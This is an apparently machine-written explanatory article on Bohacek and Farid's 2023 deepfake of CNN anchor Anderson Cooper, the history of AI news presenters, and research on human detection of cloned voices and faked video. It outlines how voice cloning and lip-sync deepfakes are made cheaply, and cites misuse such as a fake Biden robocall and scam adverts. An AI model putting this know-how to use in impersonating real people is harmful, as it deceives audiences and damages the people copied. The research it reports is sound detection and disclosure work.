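# Matyas Bohacek and Hany Farid's AI news anchor: the 2023 experiment and its implications

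## Deepfakes and television news by the summer of 2023

In 2023 Matyas Bohacek, a first-year computer science student, and Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, made an artificial copy of the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper. The copy opened CNN's hour-long special *A.I. and the Future of Humanity* that December. "The making of an AI news anchor—and its implications", their paper describing the work, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024. An AI news anchor is a computer-generated presenter, either an invented person or a copy of a real one. Bohacek and Farid made theirs to find out how much money, data and skill a convincing copy of a real person by then required.

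Until then, both men had worked mainly on detecting fakes. Farid specializes in digital forensics, which involves examining images, recordings and video for signs of tampering. Science Friday also lists misinformation and human perception among his subjects. He has since moved to Dartmouth College, according to WBUR's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). Bohacek, who also publishes as Matyáš Boháček, came to AI through sign language. He said in Radio Prague International's *Czech AI hope at Stanford* that he taught himself AI as a schoolboy because he wanted to build a translation app for deaf users, and no fixed set of rules could cover the many ways people make the same sign.

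Bohacek and Farid had already worked together on detecting deepfakes. In March 2022, a few weeks into the Russian invasion of Ukraine, a crude video in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy seemed to surrender spread on social media and ran briefly on Ukrainian television before people debunked it. Bohacek was still at secondary school in Prague when he and Farid described a way to detect future deepfakes of Zelenskyy in *Protecting world leaders against deep fakes using facial, gestural, and vocal mannerisms* (Boháček and Farid, 2022). They cut 506 minutes of genuine footage of him into ten-second segments and measured 20 features of the face and head, 12 of the arms and 8 of the voice. Software then computed how strongly each pair of features varied together, 780 correlations in all. For example, Zelenskyy tends to gesture with his left arm while his right hangs at his side, a habit that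 an impersonator would probably miss. They tracked the arms with a technique from Bohacek's research on sign language.

With all three kinds of feature combined, the system rejected every decoy and every fake in the test, though the actual deepfakes of Zelenskyy came to only about three minutes of video. It also protected only one man and needed at least eight hours of footage to do so, which is practical for a president but hardly anyone else. Bohacek and Farid wrote that deepfakes kept improving while making them took less and less data, computing power and skill. They would test the claim about falling requirements in practice by making their copy of Cooper.

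### How the main kinds of deepfake work

A deepfake is an image, audio recording or video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. The word combines "deep learning", the training of many-layered neural networks on examples, with "fake". It began as the name of a Reddit user in late 2017, according to *Using deepfakes for experiments in the social sciences*. That user published the code, and others soon made deepfakes too. The earliest deepfakes were pornography made without the consent of the people shown. In *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes*, Boháček and Farid (2022) trace the basic idea to Video Rewrite, a 1997 system that altered footage of a speaker so that they appeared to say new words. The word "deepfake" first referred only to video but now also covers audio and still images.

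A face-swap deepfake replaces one person's face with another's and keeps the original movements. *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (2025) defines the replaced area as running from chin to eyebrow and from cheek to cheek, so the hair, neck, body and background still come from the original footage. Much of the early software relied on a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that improve by working against each other. One produces images of the target's face, and the other tries to tell them from real photographs. The method often needed a large amount of footage. It also left a weakness that Agarwal, El-Gaaly and colleagues, including Farid, used for detection in *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Appearance and Behavior* (2020). The face in a swap belongs to one person, but the expressions and head movements belong to another. If a recognition program matches the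 face and the movements to different people, the video is probably a fake.

A lip-sync deepfake starts from real video of the target. Software regenerates only the mouth region, frame by frame, so that the lips fit a new audio track. Everything else is genuine, including the gestures and the studio. News anchors provide a great deal of usable footage because they mostly sit still and face the camera. Early systems worked for one individual at a time, while later ones could be applied to people in general. One of the later programs, Wav2Lip, became a standard of comparison for footage filmed in uncontrolled conditions, according to *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026).

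The new audio can come from voice cloning, which trains or conditions a speech model on recordings of one person so that it reads any typed script in that person's voice. A related technique, voice conversion, starts from a recording of another speaker and changes the voice while keeping the words. A cloned voice can deceive by itself, over the telephone or laid over existing footage. Combined with lip-syncing, it produces a video in which a real person appears to deliver a script they never saw.

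Another type, the puppet-master deepfake, uses a performer's expressions and head movements to animate someone else's face. Agarwal and colleagues noted that by 2020 some systems could do this in real time with an ordinary consumer camera.

### Artificial presenters before the Cooper copy

Broadcasters had been trying out synthetic presenters for some years. On 7 November 2018, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua and the search company Sogou showed a virtual host that China Daily's *AI virtual anchor debuts* (2018) called the world's first to replicate a human. Its designers modelled it on Qiu Hao, a Xinhua presenter who came to the launch. *And now for something completely different* (Cadell, 2018) described visitors taking selfies with Qiu and his double. An English-speaking version had the face and voice of another Xinhua anchor, Zhang Zhao.

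An operator typed in a news text, and the system read it aloud in the presenter's voice and generated matching facial expressions and lip movements. Xinhua promised a newsreader that could work 24 hours a day and cut production costs. Its claim that the anchor read as naturally as a professional made a BBC presenter, Simon McCoy, burst out laughing on air. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, found the anchor hard to watch for more than a few minutes. Connecticut Public's *AI News Anchor Makes Debut In China* quotes him calling it "very flat, very single-paced". Sogou's marketing staff could not tell Cadell when the technology would go into use. Three months later Xinhua announced a female anchor, Xin Xiaomeng, and an improved male one who could stand up and gesture, as Steger (2019) reported.

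Xinhua, a state agency, worked with a large technology company to build its anchor as a copy of a real presenter, who stood next to it at the launch. This was little evidence of what an outsider could do to an anchor who had not agreed to be copied.

The next well-known case came from propagandists and cost much less to produce. Graphika, an American company that studies online networks, had for years been following a pro-Chinese influence operation it calls Spamouflage. In late 2022 its analysts found two videos, each between one and a half and three minutes long, from Wolf News, an outlet that almost certainly did not exist. In one, a male presenter attacked the US government's record on gun violence. In the other, a woman stressed the importance of US-Chinese cooperation.

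Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, published in February 2023, describes how analysts identified two presenters as computer-generated avatars. They first thought the presenters were paid actors, because an unconnected operation in Pakistan had hired people to read scripts for the same purpose. A reverse image search then found the same two faces in marketing videos in English, Arabic, Romanian and Spanish. In one, an advertisement for freight brokers, the man introduced himself as "Mr. Cruise" and said he was an avatar. Both were stock characters, "Jason" and "Anna", from Synthesia, a London company that sells video presenters for purposes such as staff training. A subscription started at $30 a month, and a video took minutes to make.

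The avatars spoke in a near monotone with stiff faces, the sound lagged behind the picture, and they blinked too slowly, according to Popular Science's *This fictitious news show is entirely produced by AI and deepfakes*. The scripts had grammatical errors throughout. None of the Wolf News videos that Graphika found had drawn more than 300 views, so they can have persuaded very few people. But specialists in influence operations had at first taken the presenters for human beings. The flaws were probably easier to identify once viewers knew the presenters were AI-generated.

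Jack Stubbs of Graphika told the AFP news agency that this was the first time the company had seen a state-aligned operation use AI-generated video of a fictitious person for deceptive political content, as The Globe Post's *Deepfake 'News Anchors' in Pro-China Footage* (2023) reported. Synthesia's terms already prohibited political content, but the company banned the customers responsible only after the videos were out. Other, unidentified users had by then used the same tools to target audiences in Burkina Faso. In January 2023, China introduced rules that require deepfake services to verify their users' identities and label what they produce.

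### Real anchors in fake clips

Viewers have no reason to trust a stock avatar like "Jason", which makes it less useful to a propagandist than a familiar anchor like Cooper. In May 2023, shortly after CNN held a town hall with Donald Trump, Donald Trump Jr. tweeted a nine-second clip in which Cooper seemed to praise the former president's performance in vulgar terms. The clip was real video of Cooper dubbed with an AI imitation of his voice. "I'm told this is real," Trump Jr. wrote, "but who knows these days". Two days later his father posted the same clip on his own platform, Truth Social.

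The clip was sloppily made. Popular Science's *Trump shares AI-altered fake clip of Anderson Cooper* found that Twitter users attached a note marking it as fake, and that many of the replies on both platforms treated it as a clumsy parody. One commenter wrote, "Real or not, it's the truth just the same." The clip mostly failed to deceive people, but it showed that a leading presidential candidate would share a cloned voice of a working journalist, and that a fake could please viewers it did not fool.

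By the autumn, with the Cooper experiment already under way, anchors were appearing in several kinds of fakes. Some were scams. The Star's *News anchors targeted by deepfake scammers on Facebook* describes a video in which CNN's Wolf Blitzer appeared to sell a diabetes drug, and another in which Gayle King of CBS seemed to endorse weight-loss products. In October, a genuine video of the CNN correspondent Clarissa Ward taking cover from rockets near the Israel-Gaza border went viral with fabricated audio that undermined her reporting.

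The deepfakes that drew the largest audiences were closer to black comedy. Alexandra S. Levine reported in *Forbes* on Krishna Sahay, a TikTok and YouTube performer who put himself into fake news segments with more than a dozen real anchors. They appeared to interview him as the survivor of a school shooting, and his answers implied that he had been the gunman. One fake with Margaret Brennan, host of CBS's *Face the Nation*, got more than 300,000 likes on TikTok, while the most popular video posted that day by the programme's own account got 7,000. TikTok required creators to label realistic AI content, but most of Sahay's videos carried no label. TikTok banned him while Levine was reporting the story, but other users had already reposted the videos.

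Likes are weak evidence of belief, and many of those 300,000 people may have enjoyed the Brennan segment as a joke. Levine also wrote that the outcome people feared most, a fake that swings an election or a share offering, had not happened. Kevin Goldberg, a lawyer at the Freedom Forum, a free-speech non-profit, told her that existing law could handle the new medium and warned against overreacting. Farid was more worried. He said that viewers know and trust many anchors, and that the familiar format of the news makes even an unfamiliar anchor seem trustworthy. He judged the fakes "still not perfect" but very good, particularly to someone scrolling quickly on a phone.

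### The question behind the experiment

In the abstract of a 2024 talk, *From Open-Source to Primetime*, Bohacek described two events of the summer of 2023 as the starting point for the experiment. The Writers Guild of America was on strike, and the presidential campaign was beginning, with several advertisements circulating that contained convincingly altered video and audio of political rivals. Bohacek saw deepfakes as a common element, threatening creative jobs in Hollywood and spreading disinformation in the campaign. People were arguing heatedly about both issues without knowing how large the threat was or who could carry it out.

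Both debates depended partly on how hard it was to make a convincing copy of a real person. If it took a Hollywood studio and a large set of training recordings, few organisations could do it, and unions and regulators would know whom to bargain with or watch. If it was, in Bohacek's phrase, "accessible to an average programmer", millions of people could do it, and most of them had no reputation to protect. The public examples at the time didn't settle the question. Wolf News had been cheap to make, but its presenters were stock characters whom nobody would recognise. The fake Cooper clip from May imitated a famous man, but it was unconvincing and lasted only nine seconds. Bohacek and Farid therefore set out to make a photorealistic copy of a real anchor using open-source tools, a limited amount of data from the internet and a consumer laptop.

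## Making the artificial Anderson Cooper and putting it on air

Bohacek and Farid were the whole team. In *From Open-Source to Primetime*, Bohacek put the work at "a few weeks", while Farid, writing in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *This Month in Generative AI* (2025), put it at nearly three months. Bohacek may have counted only the time spent working, and Farid the whole period from start to finish. When CNN filmed an interview with Bohacek three weeks after he left school, probably in early summer, he already described the voice as finished. The programme aired in December, so there was time for the work to continue after the interview.

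### From a typed script to a talking face

Farid classed the copy as a lip-sync deepfake. In this kind of fake, the software shapes the mouth to fit the sound, so the sound has to come first. The process runs from a written script to a cloned voice to the picture.

Bohacek told CNN that he and Farid trained a model to speak in Cooper's style and gave it a text, and "in a couple of seconds, we had the perfect audio." Such models learn to turn text into natural-sounding speech from recordings paired with transcripts, usually from many speakers. Recordings of the target then need to supply only what is particular to that person, such as pitch, accent and rhythm, so a clone needs far less audio than a synthetic voice built from scratch. Some systems use the target's recordings for further training, while others convert a short sample into a list of numbers that guides an already trained model.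 Either way, nearly all the effort comes at the start, and producing another sentence takes little more than typing it.

The picture stage once needed an enormous amount of video. *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?* (Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2017 system that learned Barack Obama's mouth movements from nearly two million frames of his weekly addresses. Wav2Lip, published in 2020, works on people it was never trained on. Its designers trained one network to detect whether lips match a sound, then used its output to correct a second network that draws the lips.

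The results still tend to have small faults. *A Lightweight Pipeline for Noisy Speech Voice Cloning and Accurate Lip Sync* (2025) describes a later attempt to combine ready-made voice and lip-sync models using very little data, with Angelina Jolie's voice as the target. It reports slight inconsistencies where the new lips met the rest of the face, and a slight drift in timing between sound and picture. Three casual viewers thought the voice resembled Jolie's and were comfortable with the lip movements, but the showing was informal. Faults like these are easier to miss on a telephone than on a television screen, where Cooper's copy had to be convincing.

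Bohacek gave two descriptions of the software he used. The abstract of his 2024 talk mentions "only open-source tools and models", and the script that CNN broadcast also credited open-source tools. But in the CNN interview, he said the voice came from "one of the online tools that's out there". Both could be true, since people often run open-source code through a website. Google Colaboratory, for example, runs it on Google's computers and is free within limits. He could also have meant a commercial service. In a July 2023 interview carried by Connecticut Public (2023), Farid said that anybody's voice could be cloned on a commercial website for $5 a month.

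The copy would have been cheap to make in either case. But a company that runs a cloning website can refuse a customer or close an account, as Synthesia did after the Wolf News videos, while nobody can take back open-source software that someone has already downloaded. Using a consumer laptop would also be less impressive if a company's servers had produced the voice.

### The broadcast of 3 December 2023

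CNN aired *A.I. and the Future of Humanity* at 8 p.m. on a Sunday as an episode of Cooper's series *The Whole Story*. In a press release the week before, CNN (2023) promised a report by correspondent Nick Watt on the benefits and dangers of AI but did not mention the artificial Cooper.

The real Cooper spoke first. He welcomed viewers, gave his name and cited a remark by the chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI could prove more profound than electricity or fire. Then the copy took over unannounced. It asked whether AI could one day replace humans, mentioned the service and manufacturing jobs that were already turning to AI, and finished by saying of journalists and news anchors, "Perhaps it already has."

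At that point the real Cooper returned and told viewers that "what you just saw and heard a moment ago was not actually me." The copy then introduced itself as an AI-generated Anderson Cooper. Cooper explained that he had never spoken the words viewers had heard, and that CNN had asked "a young student in California" to create the artificial version. The copy said that it had been made in a few weeks with open-source tools, and that the technology would get much better. When the copy asked how people would know what was real, Cooper finished the question with "And what is not?"

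Bohacek's abstract describes the deepfake as having opened the show. That fairly describes the introduction, although the real Cooper spoke first. According to CNN's rush transcript, the deepfake spoke about a hundred words in all, only 44 of them before Cooper revealed the trick. Those 44 words would take perhaps fifteen to twenty seconds at a newsreader's pace. Viewers had little time or reason to become suspicious, since the real Cooper had just introduced himself.

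Radio Prague International later reported that even Cooper's colleagues could not tell that the copy was fake. The broadcaster did not specify who had watched it or under what conditions, so the story is an anecdote. Farid was more modest in 2025, calling the copy "good enough to air on national television" but much less convincing than what he could make by then.

The result aired on television before scientists could read about it. Dickman, Farid and Bohacek (2023) discussed the work in *Making a digital dupe of Anderson Cooper*, published in *Science* on 22 December, and the full paper followed in January.

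### What made the task easier

Later in the programme, Watt told Bohacek that "any high school kid, no offense" could now put words into an anchor's mouth. Bohacek had just finished high school, but he and his adviser already knew from their detection work which faults give fakes away. Someone with that knowledge can see what is wrong with a failed version.

Cooper was also a convenient subject. An anchor reads prepared sentences in an even tone, so the copy did not have to interrupt anyone, laugh or turn to look at a guest. Bohacek and Farid used only a limited amount of material from the internet, but they could choose it from years of well-lit, clearly recorded broadcasts, and few private individuals have comparable recordings online.

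CNN helped as well. It had asked for the copy, its presenter took part in the broadcast, and its producers could have dropped the idea if the result had looked poor. They also decided how long the copy stayed on screen and placed it between passages by the real Cooper. A forger working against an anchor's wishes would have the same public footage but none of that support. However, the forger could settle for a less convincing copy, because a short clip on social media plays on a small screen, often in poor quality, and does not have to satisfy a television producer.

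### A test with beginners

Mehta and colleagues, most of them at New York University, had run an experiment that comes close to testing Watt's remark. They recruited people through a university mailing list and gave them two hours to make a deepfake of Kevin, a member of the research team, saying, "Hello everyone, my name is Kevin and this is a Deepfake video". Participants received three videos of Kevin, each about an hour long, and a six-second clip of another person saying the sentence.

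The researchers called these people novices because they had no direct expertise in making deepfakes. Only three of the 39 had ever tried making one, for fun, with free mobile apps. But all of them had taken at least an introductory course in computing or visual effects, and 11 had studied machine learning. Anyone stuck for more than ten minutes could ask the researchers for directions, but the researchers would not fix their code.

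Participants found their own tools in the first session. The researchers then invited them back for a second, and 29 returned. This time the researchers supplied two open-source programs, Real-Time Voice Cloning for the audio and Wav2Lip for the video, with tutorials for both.

| Result after two hours | Own choice of tools (39 people) | Tools supplied (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Fake voice and fake video | 9 (23.1%) | 17 (58.6%) |
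| Fake video only | 6 (15.4%) | 0 |
| Fake voice only | 4 (10.2%) | 9 (31.0%) |
| Neither | 20 (51.3%) | 3 (10.4%) |

Mehta and colleagues concluded that finding the right tool was the main obstacle, followed by getting it to work. The two sessions are not quite comparable, because everyone in the second had already spent two hours on the same problem, and the ten people who did not return may have been the ones who had struggled. Still, if all ten had returned and failed, the success rate would have been 17 out of 39, or 44 per cent, nearly twice the original rate. The requests for help in the first session suggest that the technical work mattered at least as much as the search. Half were about code that would not run, either on Google Colaboratory or on the participant's own computer, and only one in seven were about finding a tool.

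A participant succeeded by using deepfake software to produce both audio and video, regardless of quality. To judge the quality, the researchers showed the results to five people in their twenties, who knew the videos might be fake. The viewers rejected every video. Many from the first session were visibly distorted, some with Kevin's hair and beard around another person's eyes and mouth, and none of the voices sounded closely like his.

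The videos from the second session were much better. With the sound off, all five examiners found them realistic and free of distortion. But the voice sounded only vaguely like Kevin, and careful viewing showed that the lips were slightly out of time in places. So beginners with a tutorial could already produce a good picture in two hours. Their voice program, however, dated from 2019. Bohacek, who used an unspecified online tool in 2023, called his audio perfect. The students might well have come closer to Kevin's voice with the services Farid was describing that summer.

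Other features of the experiment could have raised or lowered the success rates. Kevin faced the camera throughout his footage, which makes a fake easier and is less common outside a studio. The participants were young university students, so their success rates are little guide to how the general public would do. But they had only two hours, and many said they could have finished with more time. A person with a reason to deceive could spend a week on it, or pay someone else to do it. The experiment supports a narrower claim than Watt's: in 2023 many students with some computing experience could produce a deepfake of a chosen person, but the ones they made in an afternoon would not have been good enough for television.

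### How far the effort fell

Cheap deepfakes of real people existed before Bohacek started. In February 2023 Ethan Mollick, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania, posted a video of himself giving a lecture he had never given. According to LAist's *It Takes A Few Dollars And 8 Minutes To Create A Deepfake*, he asked ChatGPT to write what Ethan Mollick would say about entrepreneurship. He gave a voice-cloning tool a one-minute recording of himself talking about an unrelated subject, "like cheese", then put the resulting audio and a photograph into an app that moved the mouth and eyes and added a shrug. The process took eight minutes and cost $11.

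Mollick's double was stiff and its mouth moved oddly, though someone who did not know him well might not have noticed. His experiment and Bohacek's both date from 2023, when almost anyone could buy a passable copy of a person in minutes, but making one fit for national television still took a skilled student weeks or months.

That gap had narrowed sharply by February 2025, when Farid made a video of himself speaking French and German in three minutes. He described the lip-syncing as nearly flawless and found the result far more convincing than the Cooper copy. His mother, a former French teacher, said the accent was even Parisian, while a younger French colleague thought it sounded dated. This is one man's opinion of his own video, for which he was a willing subject. But Farid had advised on the Cooper copy and examines fakes for a living, so he was well placed to compare the two.

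Voice cloning was already cheap in July 2023, when Farid quoted a price of $5 a month. He gave the same figure after the November 2024 presidential election, in his Cairo Review article *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes*. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. According to Farid's article, the political consultant Steven Kramer was among those responsible. Paul Carpenter, a magician and hypnotist, was paid $150 to make the audio, using the commercial voice-cloning service ElevenLabs. Carpenter didn't need a laboratory or an expert adviser, though he also didn't have to make a video.

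Forgers also need less recorded speech than they once did, at least by the estimates of people in the field. A reporter for LAist wrote in 2023 that two minutes of audio and about a dollar would produce a passable clone of one's own voice. Mollick had managed with one minute. After the 2024 election, Farid put the requirement at as little as 30 seconds. Bohacek told Radio Prague International in 2025 that five to ten seconds of audio and one picture of the face were enough to make a video of a person saying anything.

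These figures are rules of thumb from different people using different tools, and nobody held quality constant as the sample got shorter. Length was also never the only thing that mattered. Mehta and colleagues gave their students three hours of recordings of Kevin, and the resulting voice was only vaguely like his. The biggest change was probably in how much a model could do with a short recording. If Bohacek's estimate is even roughly right, a voicemail greeting and a profile photograph would now be enough, without the years of studio footage that made Cooper such a convenient subject.

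## Whether people can tell a copied voice or face from the real one

The CNN broadcast showed that a student and his adviser could make something a television network would air. It didn't show how many viewers the copy would fool, because nobody measured that, and the anecdote about Cooper's colleagues is not a substitute for a test. The broadcast was also a single short clip. In *From Open-Source to Primetime*, Bohacek treats the prime-time broadcast as the measure of success and mentions no test on viewers.

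A proper test has many people judge a mix of genuine and fake recordings, and counts both the fakes they miss and the genuine recordings they call fake. Someone who calls every recording fake will catch all the fakes but get every genuine one wrong.

### Cloned voices

Farid and colleagues, including Emily Cooper, a vision scientist at Berkeley, later ran such a test on voices. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) drew on recordings of 220 American speakers. The researchers used ElevenLabs, the service behind the fake Biden call, to clone each voice from two recorded responses. They then had each clone repeat what its speaker had said in other recordings. The clips averaged about five seconds, and 604 people recruited online listened to them.

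Of these listeners, 304 heard two clips in a row and decided whether the same person was speaking. The researchers did not tell them that any of the voices might be artificial. When one clip was genuine and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners answered "same person" about 80 per cent of the time. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the typical listener gave that answer only 11 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have produced it 50 per cent of the time in both cases.

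The other 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. Half the clips were real, so guessing would again score 50 per cent. They correctly identified 61 per cent of the clones and 67 per cent of the real voices. About a fifth of the listeners did no better than chance on the clones.

The 80 per cent measures how well the clones imitated particular people and the 60 per cent measures how well listeners spotted AI, so a higher figure is worse for listeners in the first case and better in the second. A listener may recognise whose voice a clone imitates and still notice that it sounds synthetic. The question of likeness probably comes up more often in daily life, because people who hear a familiar voice on the telephone or television think about who is speaking and rarely about whether the speaker is human.

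*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Queen Mary University of London and University College London. The researchers used ElevenLabs to clone 40 speakers from about four minutes of speech each. Fifty people in Britain then heard the clones mixed with 40 genuine recordings. They judged the clones to be human 58 per cent of the time and the real people 62 per cent of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When 50 new listeners repeated the task with a wider mix of voices, the figures were 70 and 72 per cent.

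Since people may lean towards answering "human" whatever they hear, the researchers also calculated a statistic called d-prime, which separates that habit from real ability:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The measure d′ = z(H) − z(F) shows how well listeners tell human voices from artificial ones. H is the share of human voices that listeners called human, F is the share of artificial voices they called human, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A listener who cannot tell the two apart has equal shares and a d′ of zero. The average d′ was 0.10 in the first experiment and 0.13 in the second. The group averages of Barrington and colleagues give a d′ of roughly 0.7, which is clearly better but still modest.

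Both teams used the same company's cloning service, so the difference probably came partly from the recordings. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and background noise from every clip, real or fake, and remade any clones with obvious faults. Barrington's listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech, but Lavan's heard each voice read only a single sentence. Lavan's harder test may be closer to the Cooper case, because a forger would also discard bad takes and a news anchor reads from a script.

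The London team also tested voices that ElevenLabs had invented without copying anyone. Listeners took these for human only 41 per cent of the time, so clones of particular people were more convincing. The clones also seem to have made listeners doubt real speakers. Listeners judged the same 40 genuine recordings to be human 81 per cent of the time when the alternative was the invented voices, but only 62 per cent of the time when it was the clones.

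Only one of these experiments used newsreaders. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of four well-known presenters, including Lester Holt of NBC and Sophie Raworth of the BBC, using at least an hour of YouTube audio for each. A light memory task did not generally make the 30 participants less accurate, although the researchers had suspected that people scrolling through social media would be too distracted to notice fakes. Showing related news footage along with the voice made participants significantly more accurate. With so few people, this is weak evidence about the general public.

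Gohsen and colleagues also reviewed 12 earlier studies of voice fakes. In many of them, human accuracy was between 60 and 80 per cent. The choice of synthesis software alone could change average accuracy by up to 20 per cent. In one study, people who knew a university professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice only 37 per cent of the time. A background in computing did not improve accuracy.

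### Video and still faces

Viewers did best when judging political speeches. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, ran five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants and 44 speeches, 32 of them by Joe Biden or Donald Trump. In one, 501 people judged whether speeches were real or fabricated. They were right 57 per cent of the time with a transcript, 64 per cent with silent video, 81 per cent with audio alone and 86 per cent with video and sound. The way the politician spoke helped them more than the content of the speech.

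The fakes in that experiment used the voices of human impersonators. For the next experiment, the researchers improved the pictures with 2023 software and gave some of the fakes a synthetic voice from a model trained on the presidents' speech. The 302 participants identified 83 per cent of the fakes with an impersonator's voice and 72 per cent of those with a synthetic voice. Of all the fakes in these studies, the synthetic-voice videos are the closest match to the Cooper copy, because they show famous men delivering prepared words and date from the same year. But Bohacek and Farid's copy could have been better or worse than these fakes.

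In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared people with detection software at the University of Florida. In their first study, 2,203 students each rated 200 faces, half photographs and half generated by AI. The students were right 49 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, and mistook 69 per cent of the generated faces for real ones. The better of two detection programs scored 97 per cent.

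With video, people did better than the software. Another 1,901 students watched 70 ten-second clips of strangers talking and were right 63 per cent of the time, while the better program was right 49 per cent of the time. The University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* suggests that people noticed inconsistencies in movement, expression and timing. Students who scored higher on analytical thinking did slightly better, and those in a good mood did slightly worse. But all the personal traits the researchers measured, together with age, gender and whether the clip had sound, explained only about a tenth of the variation.

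The students outperformed the software partly because it did so badly. They caught only half of the fake videos, but their overall score was helped by recognising 75 per cent of the genuine ones. The program caught 83 per cent of the fakes, but it also labelled 86 per cent of the genuine videos as fake. The researchers chose detectors that had not been trained on this collection of videos. That is a fair test of how older software handles unfamiliar fakes, but it shows little about how well the best detectors of 2026 could do.

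### Why the results differ

The table shows how often people gave the right answer for genuine and for fake material. Random guessing would score 50% in either column.

| Study | Material | Genuine items judged genuine | Fakes judged fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Cloned voices | 67% | 61% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first experiment | Cloned voices | 62% | 42% |
| Lavan and colleagues, repeat | Cloned voices | 72% | 30% |
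| Groh and colleagues | Political video, actor's voice | 86% | 83% |
| Groh and colleagues | Political video, synthetic voice | 86% | 72% |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Still faces | 67% | 31% |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Video of strangers | 75% | 50% |

Some of the fakes are much older than the studies. The Florida videos came from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public collection released in 2020, so the results published in January 2026 are weak evidence of how well people can spot video fakes made that year. The voice clones were newer, which partly explains why listeners found them so hard to tell from real voices. But age doesn't explain everything, because the Florida faces were also made with software from around 2020, and they fooled people.

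A video gives viewers more chances to notice a mistake than a still face, which has no movement or sound to judge. Sound helped most in the political speeches, where participants knew the presidents' voices and the impersonators were imperfect. Better synthetic voices reduced that advantage. The researchers excluded clips with altered audio from the Florida videos, so only the picture was fake. The Cooper copy combined a cloned voice with regenerated lips, so the Florida result does not show how people would judge a fake of that kind.

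Most participants also knew that they were looking for fakes, which television viewers normally do not. In their last experiment, Groh and colleagues did not ask whether the speeches were fake, only what came to mind after each one. Some people still voiced suspicions, and how often depended on whether they had read, heard or watched the speech. The paper also cites an experiment by Lovato and colleagues (2024) with videos from the Deepfake Detection Challenge. Participants answered questions about how likeable the content was before they were asked whether the person was real. They were right 51 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the Florida students, who were judging authenticity from the start. The two experiments used different people and may have used different clips, so the warning may not explain the whole gap. CNN's audience had no warning either, like the listeners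 in the Barrington study who accepted a clone as the same person four times out of five.

In laboratory tests, usually about half of the material is fake. Groh and colleagues varied the share between 20 and 80 per cent and found no significant effect on how well people told real from fake. But the share does affect how far viewers can trust their own judgement. If viewers accept 75 per cent of genuine videos and 50 per cent of fakes, as the Florida students did, then 93 per cent of the videos they accept will be genuine when one video in ten is fake, but only 60 per cent when half are. According to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, though his estimate presumably covers much more than copies of real people.

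### What Bohacek and Farid came to think

Both men later concluded that people could no longer rely on their own senses to spot fakes. Bohacek told Radio Prague International in 2025 that "our brains and ears" could not tell the best current fakes from real recordings. A year or two earlier, he said, he would have advised people to look for a sixth finger or mismatched earrings. The day before the interview, he had taken a phone call and could not tell whether the caller was a person or an AI.

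Farid went further in a June 2026 *New York Times* profile. PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026) reports that he had begun to fail his own tests and quotes him as saying, "I feel like I'm going blind." Huxiu's *全球顶尖深伪专家法里德不再相信自己的眼睛* (2026), which quotes the opening of the profile in Chinese, reports that he had stopped trusting his eyes over the previous six months. He still told his students that he was confident in his abilities, but that each investigation took time. He doubted what he could tell by looking, before any forensic analysis. In July, however, WBUR reported that deepfakes were also evading detection tools he had created.

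The voice experiments largely support Bohacek and Farid. The London listeners could barely tell cloned voices from real ones, though listeners in Farid's own study did somewhat better than chance. In the published video studies, viewers spotted fakes better than either man suggests, but those fakes were made between about 2020 and 2023. None of these studies tested the kind of video Farid was struggling with in 2026. His failures and Bohacek's telephone call are personal experience, and PYMNTS gives no scores for the tests.

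Their practical conclusion holds even if viewers do better than chance. Even the participants who watched the synthetic-voice speeches of Biden and Trump missed more than a quarter of the fakes, although they knew both men's voices and were looking for fabrications.

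## What the authors concluded for journalism and disinformation

In the abstract of *From Open-Source to Primetime*, Bohacek named disinformation and lost creative jobs as the dangers of deepfakes. He promised to discuss the technology's "current ability to deceive and shake industries" and to suggest solutions. The suggestion that AI had perhaps already replaced news anchors came from the script that Cooper's copy read on CNN. The abstract doesn't predict that such copies will put anchors out of work.

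The two dangers call for different evidence. A broadcaster that replaces its presenters with software saves money on salaries whatever viewers think of the software, but a forger needs the real presenter to stay on air and keep the audience's trust, because otherwise the copy is of little use.

### Whether AI presenters replace people

For *AI presenting information* (2025), Canavilhas, Gonçalves and colleagues searched academic databases and press reports for news organisations that had used AI anchors. They found 20 cases in 14 countries, including four in South Korea. Eleven dated from 2023. They mention CNN's artificial Cooper as a one-off but leave it out of their list.

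The news organisations used these presenters in different ways. The Russian broadcaster Svoye TV had an invented woman present the weather five times a day, and said it would keep its human meteorologists. The South Korean channel MBN copied its anchor Kim Ju-ha to put breaking news on air quickly. In Indonesia, tvOne's artificial newsreaders spoke local languages such as Javanese and Sundanese. Venezuelan news organisations used AI presenters after the 2024 presidential election to protect journalists from government repression.

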